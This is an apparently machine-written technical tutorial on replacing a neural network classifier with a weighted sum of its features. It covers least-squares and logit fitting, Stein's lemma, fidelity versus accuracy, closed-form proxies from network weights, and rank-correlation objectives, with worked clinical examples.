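# Approximating a neural network classifier with a weighted sum of its input features

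## What it means to replace a network with a weighted sum

A neural network classifier takes the measured properties of a case, called features, and returns the probability that the case belongs to a given class. Approximating the network with a weighted sum means finding a weight for each feature so that multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives a score that follows the network's output. The network is called the teacher, and the weighted sum is called the linear proxy, though some authors call it a linear surrogate or a linear student.

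People replace a network that predicts well with a weighted sum when they also need a rule they can read, or one that runs where a network cannot. Banks often need both. In *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022) point to European guidance that banks should understand the models they use, and to old production systems that may handle only simple operations and conditions. The technique has no settled name because its parts developed in separate fields.

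### Inside a small network

Suppose a clinic wants the probability of heart disease from $d$ named features, such as age, resting blood pressure and cholesterol. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer first computes $m$ intermediate values, the hidden units:

$$h_j = \phi\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_{ji}x_i\Big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,m$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, often $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The network then combines the hidden units and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

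$$z = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j h_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The number $z$ is the logit of $p$, which is $\log(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2, and 0.99 about 4.6. Training determines $c$ and all the $a$'s, $b$'s and $v$'s, which is 151 numbers for 13 features and 10 hidden units.

Which of them is the effect of blood pressure? Blood pressure has ten weights of its own, one for each hidden unit, and what they do to the logit depends on the rest of the network:

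$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\, a_{ji}\, \phi'\Big(b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}x_k\Big)$$

With $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$, the slope $\phi'$ is 1 for a hidden unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. So the sum includes only the units that are on for this patient. Which units are on depends on all of the patient's features together.

A made-up network with two hidden units shows how far this can go. Let $x_1$ be blood pressure and $x_2$ age, both in standard deviations from the average, and let

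$$z = \max(0,\;x_1+x_2) \;-\; 2\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$$

A small rise in blood pressure raises the logit by the same amount for a patient at $(1, 2)$, where only the first unit is on, and lowers it by that amount for a patient at $(2, 1)$, where both units are on. Craven and Shavlik (1992), in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, attribute the obscurity of networks to their large number of real-valued parameters. More parameters do make a network harder to understand, but this one has only six nonzero weights, and none of them is the effect of blood pressure, because that effect depends on which units are on.

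### What a weighted sum offers instead

The linear proxy is

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

plus a constant when the score has to match the teacher's values and not only their order. Raising $x_i$ by one unit while the other features stay put changes the score by $w_i$, for every patient. The sign of $w_i$ gives the direction. The ratio $w_i/w_k$ is an exchange rate: it tells how many units of feature $k$ make up for one unit of feature $i$. And the gap between two patients' scores splits exactly into one term per feature, $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, so anyone with a pencil can find out why one patient ranks above another.

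A weight depends on the units of its feature, so a small weight on cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre can matter more than a large weight on a yes-or-no feature. Comparing the sizes of weights makes sense only after putting the features on a common scale. If $s$ stands for a logit, raising a feature by one unit changes the logit by a fixed amount, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) makes this point about logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. For a feature with a weight of 0.5, a one-unit increase takes one patient from 50% to 62%, but another from 95% only to 97%.

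If the made-up network's inputs, blood pressure and age, are independent and normally distributed, least squares gives weights of $-0.5$ for blood pressure and $1.5$ for age, and the resulting sum accounts for 73% of the variance in the network's logit. The network has four regions, defined by which hidden units are on, with true blood pressure slopes of 0, 1, $-2$ and $-1$. The proxy's slope of $-0.5$ is the average of these four and doesn't match the true slope for any patient.

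### The procedure

In outline the method has five steps.

1. Train the teacher on cases with known outcomes, the labels, each of them 0 or 1.
2. Run the teacher on a set of cases and record its probability for each. These recorded probabilities are the soft labels.
3. Choose the weights so that $s(x)$ follows the recorded outputs.
4. Compare the proxy with the teacher on held-out data, meaning cases that neither the training nor the fitting used.
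5. Report the weights, together with the units of the features and the level of agreement.

Soft labels distinguish a patient at 55% from one at 95%, while hard labels may mark both as 1. Because the teacher supplies the target, step 2 doesn't need known outcomes, so it can use any patients with recorded features. Course slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024) allow either the teacher's training data or a new dataset with the same distribution, while the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* calls for a new dataset. The choice of data affects the weights, which are a compromise across all the cases in the fit. In the made-up network, data from a clinic whose patients nearly all resemble the one at $(1,2)$ would give blood pressure a positive weight.

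Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem, for a teacher $h$ and a readable model $g$ from some class $\mathcal{G}$, as

$$\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from the teacher, $R$ penalises complexity and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For a linear proxy, $\mathcal{G}$ contains only weighted sums, and $R$ might count the nonzero weights. Most of the interesting decisions lie in $L$.

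### Where the idea comes from

The first simple models fitted to a network's outputs were rules and trees. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) dates the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant extracted logical rules from a simple network to explain an expert system's inferences. Some later methods derive a rule for each hidden unit and then combine the rules. Others treat the network as opaque and learn only the map from inputs to outputs. A linear proxy works in this second way, so it can be fitted to any classifier, not only a network.

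The best-known early method of that kind is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features, and uses the network to label every case. When real cases run short deep in the tree, TREPAN generates new ones and has the network label those too, so that it uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. Each test has the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", which is a small weighted sum with every weight equal to 1 and a cut-off at $m$.

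Distillation was developed to make models small enough to serve many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, and trained a small network on the soft labels of a large one. On images of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained by itself and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. This closed most of the gap, but the smaller network still had two hidden layers of 800 units each and could represent nearly anything the large one did. A weighted sum cannot, so these results don't show how much of a network's performance a linear proxy will recover. Hinton and colleagues also credit part of the benefit to the probabilities of the wrong answers. A network might give a picture of a BMW a small chance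 of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, which indicates that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot. With only two classes, the probability of the wrong answer adds no information because it is one minus the probability of the right answer.

Work on distillation and work on surrogate models converged when people began to distil complex models into readable ones. Biehler and colleagues used an MLP as teacher and a decision tree as student, and describe distillation as a way to build global surrogates of complex models. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) treat the two terms as synonyms.

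### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the proxy reproduces the teacher's outputs. Accuracy is how well a model predicts the true outcomes. Zhou's definitions make the difference plain. Write $g(x)$ for the class that the simple model assigns, $f(x)$ for the teacher's class and $y$ for the truth. Then, over a set of test cases,

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[g(x)\neq f(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[g(x)\neq y]$$

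These formulas require a cut-off that turns a linear proxy's score into a class. Without a cut-off, a common measure of fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the teacher's outputs that the proxy reproduces.

Craven and Shavlik reported both accuracy and agreement for TREPAN, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. On heart-disease data, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. In recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where gene copying starts, the network reached 90.6% and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. The tree therefore matched the true labels more often than it matched the network on this task.

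Zhou showed why a proxy cannot always be both accurate and faithful to the network it approximates. When the network misclassifies a case, a proxy that copies the error gains fidelity and loses accuracy, and a proxy that corrects it does the reverse. Zhou therefore recommends choosing the measure according to the purpose. Someone who wants a readable predictor, and uses the network only to get one, should judge the proxy by its accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should judge the proxy by its fidelity and ignore accuracy, and should not count it as a success when the proxy is more accurate than the network, because the proxy then no longer describes the network.

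A linear proxy can have high fidelity to a network and still be much less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained an MLP to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear proxy to its output. The proxy reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. Against the true costs, its $R^2$ was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted to the costs themselves. This result comes from one dataset, and the task was predicting an amount rather than a class. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets separate thresholds for fidelity and accuracy when a simple rule imitates a large model. The rule's correlation with the model's probabilities on held-out data must be at least 0.85, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, though the exact cut-offs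 are conventions.

### One proxy for all cases, or one for each neighbourhood

A global proxy has one set of weights for all inputs, while a local proxy's weights need to hold only near one input. In the made-up network, the local weights for blood pressure and age are 1 and 1 around the patient at $(1,2)$, and $-1$ and 3 around the patient at $(2,1)$. Each pair is exact in its own region, but the global weights, $-0.5$ and $1.5$, are exact in neither. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes.

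Local proxies also have drawbacks. The best-known method, LIME, samples points, weights them by their distance from the case being explained and fits a simple model to the network's outputs at those points. Herbinger and colleagues note that its explanation of a single prediction can change with the definition of the neighbourhood, and that describing the whole model would take many such explanations. A clinic that wants one scoring rule for all its patients needs a global proxy, and the discussion from here on is about global proxies.

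### What remains open

A weighted sum can be fitted to the network's probabilities, to its logits, or only to its ranking, so that patients the network ranks higher also get higher sums. These targets may give different weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists rank correlation, which measures agreement in order, among the possible measures of fidelity. Choosing the weights to maximise rank correlation connects surrogate models to older statistical work in which econometricians estimated the weights of a sum from the order of outcomes alone.

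The amount of variance lost in the replacement has to be measured for each network. It was about a quarter in the made-up example, but it could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all for another network.

It is harder to settle what the weights show, even setting aside the objection that one should have trained a readable model from the start. A scientist's simplified model has some part of the world as its target, but a surrogate's target is another model, as *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. A positive weight on cholesterol therefore describes the network first, and describes hearts only as far as the network does. A close fit also doesn't show that the weights are stable. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) refitted linear surrogates to 50 random resamples of the same data and found that fit and stability often did not go together. The fit was moderate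 for both concrete strength and California house prices, yet the weights hardly changed for concrete and were the least stable of any dataset in the comparison for house prices.

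## Fitting the weights to the network's output values

If a proxy has to reproduce the network's values as well as its ranking, its weights must keep $s(x)$ close to the recorded outputs. Ordinary regression software finds such weights almost instantly. The weights depend on which cases are included in the fit, whether the target is a probability or a logit, and how heavily the loss penalises large errors.

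### Preparing the features and choosing the cases

The usual way to put the features on a common scale is to standardise them by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then gives the change in the score per standard deviation of its feature. Dividing a standardised weight by the feature's standard deviation converts it to a weight per original unit. Standardising doesn't change the scores from plain least squares. It matters more when the loss also penalises large weights, because the penalty would otherwise fall hardest on features whose units make their weights large.

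The standardised weight of a rare yes-or-no feature can look small compared with the feature's effect on the score. If 2% of patients have a condition, its standard deviation is 0.14, so going from "no" to "yes" is a step of about seven standard deviations. Having the condition therefore changes a patient's score by about seven times the standardised weight.

As in the made-up network, the choice of cases can change even the sign of a weight. This can happen with a single feature if its effect is curved. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the example of $y = x^2$. If $x$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the best-fitting line is flat. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope is 1, and between $-1$ and 0 it is $-1$. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that the best-fitting line is the same wherever the cases lie only if the relationship is a straight line. The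 cases used in the fit should therefore resemble the patients the rule will score.

A trained network always produces the same output from the same inputs, so its outputs, unlike patient outcomes, contain no noise. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the fitted weights still have sampling error whenever the function is nonlinear, because each random sample of cases falls on slightly different parts of the curve. The paper recommends estimating this error by resampling whole cases, each with its output attached, and refitting. A clinic can also reduce the error by running more patients' data through the network, which takes very little computation.

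### Predictions on cases the network has not seen

A network tends to be overconfident on the cases it was trained on. If it has memorised their outcomes, its output for each one is close to 0 or 1, so its soft labels are nearly the same as the hard labels.

Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, prove that this can ruin a student model. They construct a classification problem in which the student's error doesn't shrink to zero however many cases it gets, because the teacher's outputs on its own training cases don't reflect its outputs on new ones. Their remedy is cross-fitting:

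1. Divide the labelled cases into, say, five equal parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, train a network on the other four and record its outputs on the fold left out.
3. Fit one student to all the recorded outputs together.

Cross-fitting gives every case a soft label from a network that never trained on it. In an experiment on credit data, it raised the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The teacher and student were both random forests, which average many decision trees, and the teacher had 500 trees. A weighted sum has far less capacity to reproduce a teacher's overfitting, so the gain for a linear proxy may well be smaller.

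Cross-fitting has a drawback when the aim is to describe the clinic's own network, because the five networks that supply the soft labels are all different from it. It is then better to get the soft labels by running the clinic's network on new patients. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, found that imitation works best when the unlabelled set is much larger than the training set and doesn't overlap with it. For an image task, they added a million unlabelled pictures to the 50,000 training images. Cross-fitting is the fallback when no new patients are available and the aim is prediction.

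### Probabilities, logits and soft labels

Let $p$ be the network's probability for a case, $z$ its logit and $s$ the weighted sum, including a constant. Three losses are in common use, each summed over the cases:

$$(p-s)^2, \qquad (z-s)^2, \qquad -\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\quad\text{with } q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The weights can be fitted by minimizing squared error on probabilities, squared error on logits, or cross-entropy on soft labels. Cross-entropy treats the weighted sum as a logit, converts it to a probability $q$ and compares $q$ with the network's probability $p$. It is the loss of ordinary logistic regression with $p$ in place of the 0 or 1 label. Software that accepts only hard labels can still minimize this loss if each case appears twice, once labeled 1 with sample weight $p$ and once labeled 0 with sample weight $1-p$.

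The three losses differ in which mismatches they penalize most. The table below always shows the proxy's value as a probability, and the last column shows how much the cross-entropy exceeds its value for a perfect match.

| Network | Proxy | Squared error on probabilities | Squared error on logits | Excess cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 5.75 | 0.071 |
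| 99.9999% | 99% | 0.0001 | 85.0 | 0.010 |

Fitting a weighted sum to probabilities by least squares works poorly near 0 and 1, because probabilities are bounded and a weighted sum is not. Suppose the network's logit is exactly $2x$, which a weighted sum can match perfectly. The probability rises from 50% at $x=0$ to 88% at $x=1$, but only to 98% at $x=2$. A straight line through these values is too steep in some places and too flat in others, and for large enough $x$ it exceeds 100%. For this reason, *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses logits when fitting weighted sums to a language model. Its features record which sentences of a source text the model was given, and its target is the logit of the probability of the model's original answer. In one example, it fits a weight for each of 98 sentences from only 32 queries. This is possible because it uses LASSO, a form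 of least squares that also penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and so sets many of them to zero.

Logits have the opposite problem, because a few extremely confident cases can determine the weights for all patients. In the table's last row, both probabilities mean that the patient is almost certainly ill, yet the squared error on logits is more than 500 times as large as for the mismatch between 50% and 60%. The logits of such cases are also the least reliable, because tiny changes in probability shift them a lot. When a probability moves from 0.500 to 0.499, its logit changes by 0.004, but a move from 0.002 to 0.001 changes it by 0.69. Hinton and colleagues note that training hardly constrains very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise. A simple precaution is to cap the logits before fitting, for example at the values for 0.1% and 99.9%.

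Cross-entropy falls between the two. When the gap between $s$ and $z$ is small, the excess cross-entropy is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,(s-z)^2$$

which is squared error on logits with a weight for each case. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a patient at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The fit thus concentrates on patients about whom the network is unsure. At the best weights, the proxy's average probability also equals the network's average probability, which squared error on logits doesn't guarantee.

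Distillation methods move between these losses by dividing both $s$ and $z$ by a temperature, $T$, before converting them to probabilities. As $T$ grows, all the probabilities approach 50%, the factor $p(1-p)$ approaches 0.25 for every case, and the loss becomes squared error on logits.

Fitting logits worked best in most experiments. Ba and Caruana found that squared error on logits beat both alternatives when small networks imitated large ones. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained five image classifiers of different sizes on the outputs of one teacher. Logits gave the best accuracy for four of them and tied for best on the fifth. The smallest classifier reached 72.7% without a teacher, 72.9% with soft labels at $T=1$ and 75.5% with logits. But when some training labels were wrong, soft labels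 at a low temperature worked better, because classifiers that closely matched the logits also copied the teacher's mistakes.

These students were networks that could come close to the teacher's logits, which a weighted sum often can't. A more relevant experiment is one in which Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, far too few to copy its teacher. Temperatures between 2.5 and 4 then worked better than higher ones. A student that small must fit some cases poorly, and the loss determines which ones. Their result suggests that it is better for the proxy to miss the extreme logits than to fit them at the expense of the other cases. With only two classes, there is also less to gain from fitting to logits, because the choice affects only how much each case counts.

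### The least-squares solution

For either squared-error loss there is a formula for the best weights. Let $f(x)$ be the target, whether probability or logit, and choose $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise the average of $(f(x)-w^\top x-b)^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b = E[f(x)] - w^\top E[x]$$

so the proxy is right on average. Substituting this back and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))$, and hence

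$$w = \mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ is the table of variances and covariances of the features, and $\mathrm{Cov}(x,f(x))$ lists the covariance of each feature with the network's output. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is the feature's covariance with the output divided by the feature's variance. If they are correlated, multiplying by the inverse of $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ removes the part of each covariance that comes from the feature's correlation with the others. The inverse exists only when no feature is an exact weighted sum of the rest, so it doesn't exist if, for example, the features include body mass in both kilograms and pounds.

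### Why the weights can be average slopes

The formula doesn't mention the network's slopes, but for normally distributed (Gaussian) features the weights are exactly the average slopes. The reason is a result called Stein's lemma. For one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the normal density $\rho$ satisfies $\rho'(x) = -x\rho(x)$. Integration by parts then gives

$$E[x f(x)] = \int x f(x)\rho(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\rho'(x)\,dx = \int f'(x)\rho(x)\,dx = E[f'(x)]$$

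provided $f$ doesn't grow too fast at the extremes. The left side is the covariance of the feature with the output, and the right side is the average slope. With several features, correlated or not, the lemma becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(x,f(x)) = \mathrm{Cov}(x)\,E[\nabla f(x)]$, where the gradient $\nabla f$ lists the slopes for all the features. Putting this into the least-squares formula cancels the covariance matrix:

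$$w = E[\nabla f(x)]$$

The kinks in a network built from $\max(0,t)$ do no harm, since a case lands exactly on one with probability zero.

This is why least squares gave the made-up network's logit the weights $-0.5$ and $1.5$. Each hidden unit is on for half the patients, so the average slopes are $\tfrac12\cdot 1-\tfrac12\cdot 2$ and $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2$.

Stein's lemma also explains why fits to probabilities and logits can give different weights. The slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the logit, so a fit to probabilities averages the same slopes but counts patients more when their probability is near 0.5. For the same made-up network and patients, the fit to probabilities gives weights of about $-0.053$ for blood pressure and $0.220$ for age. Age counts 4.2 times as much as blood pressure, compared with three times in the fit to logits.

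Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used the lemma in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* to connect two ways of explaining a single prediction. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradient over random points around a case, and a variant of LIME fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs at such points. If both methods draw their points from the same Gaussian distribution, they converge to the same weights. As that distribution narrows, the weights approach the gradient at the case, as *GLIME* (2023) also shows. A global proxy for Gaussian features is therefore the same calculation with a distribution wide enough to cover all the patients.

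### Features that are not Gaussian

With one feature, a least-squares weight is an average of slopes for any reasonable distribution, though not always a plain average. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, quotes the formula of Shlomo Yitzhaki, in which the slope at a value $t$ counts in proportion to

$$E[x-E[x]\mid x>t]\;P(x>t)$$

The weight that least squares gives to the slope at each point is largest at the feature's mean and falls to zero at the ends of its range. For the curve $x^3$ with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the plain average slope is 1, but least squares gives 0.9 because it gives less weight to the steep part near 1. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) proves a version of Stein's lemma that doesn't require a continuous feature.

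With several features, interpreting a weight as an average slope requires a further condition. Kunievsky shows that a feature's weight is a weighted average of its slopes if the feature's expected value, given the other features, is a linear function of them. This average counts groups of patients more heavily when the feature varies more among them. If the relationship between the features is curved, the weight shrinks towards zero and is also biased by the part of the curve that a straight line misses.

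The bias can give weight to a feature that has no effect on the network's output. Let $x_1$ be standard normal and let $x_2$ equal $x_1^2$ plus independent noise with variance 2. Suppose the network computes $x_1^2$ and doesn't use $x_2$. Least squares gives $x_1$ a weight of 0 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.5, because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1^2$ and $x_1$ isn't. Kunievsky therefore advises analysts to look first at how the features relate to one another. Curved relationships between features don't bias the weights if the network itself is linear.

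### When least squares finds the right direction

Sometimes a network's output depends on the features only through one weighted sum, so that $f(x)=\psi(\alpha^\top x)$ for some weights $\alpha$ and curve $\psi$. Statisticians call this a single-index model. If $\psi$ is increasing, $\alpha^\top x$ ranks the patients exactly as the network does. Least squares can recover $\alpha$ up to a scale factor even when $\psi$ is strongly curved, although it fits a straight line.

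For Gaussian features this follows from Stein's lemma. The gradient of $\psi(\alpha^\top x)$ is $\psi'(\alpha^\top x)\,\alpha$, which is a multiple of $\alpha$ for every patient, so the average gradient is a multiple of $\alpha$ too. Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016), in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, trace the idea to work by Brillinger in 1983 and prove a version for elliptical distributions. In these the contours of equal density are ellipses of one shape around one centre. The normal distribution is an example, and some elliptical distributions have heavier tails. What the proof needs is that the expected value of each feature, given $\alpha^\top x$, is a linear function of $\alpha^\top x$. In that case

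$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,f(x)) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,\alpha, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\psi(\alpha^\top x),\,\alpha^\top x\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha^\top x)}$$

and the least-squares formula returns $w=\lambda\alpha$. Under these conditions it makes no difference to the ranking whether the target is the probability or the logit, because changing the target changes only $\lambda$. The made-up network isn't a single-index model, since its two hidden units use different weighted sums, and so its exchange rate did change.

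The method fails when $\lambda$ is zero. If $\psi(t)=t^2$ and the features are Gaussian with mean zero, the rising and falling halves of the curve cancel and every weight is zero. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, simulated cases approaching this failure, using ten Gaussian features and the curve $kt^4+t^3/k$. The estimated direction was good for small $k$, when the increasing cubic part dominates, and became worse as $k$ grew. They also show that $\lambda$ is positive whenever $\psi$ is increasing and not flat, so this failure mainly affects networks whose output is high at both ends of the index.

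A more common problem is that the features aren't elliptically distributed, and yes-or-no features never are. Take a network that computes $(x_1+x_2)^3$, where $x_2$ is standard normal and $x_1$ is independently $-1$ or 1 with equal chance. Equal positive weights would rank every patient as the network does, but least squares gives 4 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. The network ranks a patient at $(1,\,0)$ above one at $(-1,\,1.9)$, while the fitted sum gives them 4 and 7.4, which reverses their order. If $x_1$ had been normal too, both weights would have been 6.

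### Computing the proxy from the network's own weights

All the fits so far require running the network on a set of cases. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) avoids this for networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that the features are Gaussian with known mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and calculates the best weighted sum directly from the network's parameters.

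Write $a_j$ for the list of weights into hidden unit $j$. Before the nonlinear function, the unit computes $y_j=b_j+a_j^\top x$. A weighted sum of Gaussian features is itself Gaussian, so $y_j$ has mean $m_j=b_j+a_j^\top\mu$ and variance $\sigma_j^2=a_j^\top\Sigma a_j$. By Stein's lemma,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(x,\phi(y_j)\big)=\Sigma a_j\,E[\phi'(y_j)]$$

For $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$, the average slope $E[\phi'(y_j)]$ is the probability that the unit is on, which is $\Phi(m_j/\sigma_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Adding up the hidden units and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the weights of the linear proxy:

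$$w=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_j}{\sigma_j}\right)a_j$$

Each hidden unit contributes its incoming weights, scaled by its effect on the logit and by how often it is on. For a network with 13 features and 10 hidden units, this takes ten values of $\Phi$ and a little arithmetic. A similar formula gives the mean output, which determines the constant. The weights could instead be estimated by sampling random cases. In the bound of Agarwal and colleagues, the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, although they needed far fewer in practice.

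The formula applies to the logit, not to the probability, which is computed from the logit by one more nonlinear function. Belrose and Rigg defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian assumes the least about the data. They argue that the proxy therefore reflects the network more than the peculiarities of one dataset. They also extend the method to mixtures of Gaussians, for instance with one Gaussian for each class.

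The same approach gives the best quadratic approximation, which also includes the squares and pairwise products of the features, so it can capture some of the interactions that a weighted sum misses. The computation required grows quickly with the number of features. Thirteen features have 91 squares and products, but an image of 784 pixels has 307,720, and the covariance matrix needed for the exact solution then has more than 90 billion entries.

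Belrose and Rigg tested the approximations on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer and an output for each of the ten digits. They measured the fraction of variance in the outputs that each approximation left unexplained at many points during training. The linear approximation's unexplained fraction fell at first, then rose sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic approximation's unexplained fraction hardly changed over the same period, and the quadratic still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training. They conclude that the network learns a mostly linear function first and then adds mostly quadratic structure. If that holds for other data, a network that trains for longer will tend to be harder to replace with a weighted sum.

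Two details of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the 95% figure. The exact quadratic solution for mixtures of Gaussians on MNIST would have taken too much computation, so Belrose and Rigg started from the formula for standard Gaussian inputs and adjusted the coefficients on random samples. They also measured the variance on artificial images drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the digits, not on the digits themselves.

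They also used the test images to check whether the network depends on the directions used by the linear approximation. The approximation has ten lists of 784 weights, one for each digit, which span ten directions in the space of images. Belrose and Rigg ordered these directions by importance, removed them from every image and ran the original network on the results. Removing four directions brought its accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to guessing, although a person could still read the digits. The network clearly needs the information in these directions, but it may combine that information in ways that no weighted sum can. The test is therefore evidence that the linear approximation uses the right inputs, not that it reproduces the network's outputs. A clinic could run the same check on its own network by removing the single direction $w$ from the patients' standardised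 features and measuring the network's remaining accuracy.

For data that are far from Gaussian, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting with their formula and then refining the weights on real samples. Networks with more hidden layers are harder to approximate because the inputs to the second layer are no longer Gaussian, even when the features are. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) addresses part of this problem with algorithms for estimating the average output of networks with many layers, but these networks have random weights rather than trained ones.

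## Fitting the weights to the network's ranking

A clinic with ten appointments for the patients at greatest risk needs to know who those patients are, but not whether the tenth has a risk of 71% or 78%. Any score that ranks patients in the same order as the network will pick the same ten, so it makes sense here to fit the weights to the network's ranking and ignore its output values.

Fitting the weights to the network's ranking makes it unnecessary to choose between probabilities and logits, because an increasing transformation of the network's output doesn't change the order of the cases. It also prevents a few cases on which the network is extremely confident from determining the weights, because the highest logit is one rank above the second highest, however far apart the two are.

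The order can also be right when the values are wrong. *Convergence guarantee for the sparse monotone single index model* (2021) gives the example of labels recorded wrongly at random. Suppose a hospital's records list 10% of ill patients as healthy and 5% of healthy patients as ill, whatever their features. A patient whose true risk is $p$ then appears in the records as ill with probability $0.05+0.85p$, so a risk of 99% becomes 89% and a risk of 1% becomes 6%. A network that learns these records well gives distorted probabilities but ranks patients in the correct order, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

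### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Give the case with the lowest output rank 1 and the case with the highest rank $n$. Let $R(z_i)$ be case $i$'s rank by the network and $R(s_i)$ its rank by the weighted sum. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, as in *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026):

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (R(z_i)-\bar R)(R(s_i)-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R(z_i)-\bar R)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (R(s_i)-\bar R)^2}} = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

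Here $\bar R$ is the average rank and $d_i=R(z_i)-R(s_i)$. The second form holds only when there are no ties. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) uses rho to compare how two models rank the same images. Values near 1 mean the rankings are nearly identical, values near 0 mean they agree weakly, and negative values mean they are reversed.

Kendall's tau compares the cases two at a time. It is the share of pairs that the two scores order alike minus the share they order oppositely:

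$$\tau=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sgn}(z_i-z_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(s_i-s_j)$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive number, $-1$ for a negative one and 0 for zero. A tied pair therefore adds nothing to the sum. The version in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also adjusts the denominator for ties. Ties can come from rounding: a network's probabilities of 0.99997 and 0.999999 both become 1.000 at three decimals, so it is safer to rank the logits.

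*Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss* (2024) uses tau within each case, to train a student model to rank the classes in the same order as its teacher. A yes-or-no classifier has only two classes, so each case gives only one pair to rank, and a linear proxy has to compare cases with each other instead.

Both measures become objectives for fitting when $s_i=w^\top x_i$. The task is to find the $w$ that maximises

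$$\rho(w)=\mathrm{corr}\big(R(z_i),\,R(w^\top x_i)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad \tau(w)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sgn}(z_i-z_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(w^\top(x_i-x_j)\big)$$

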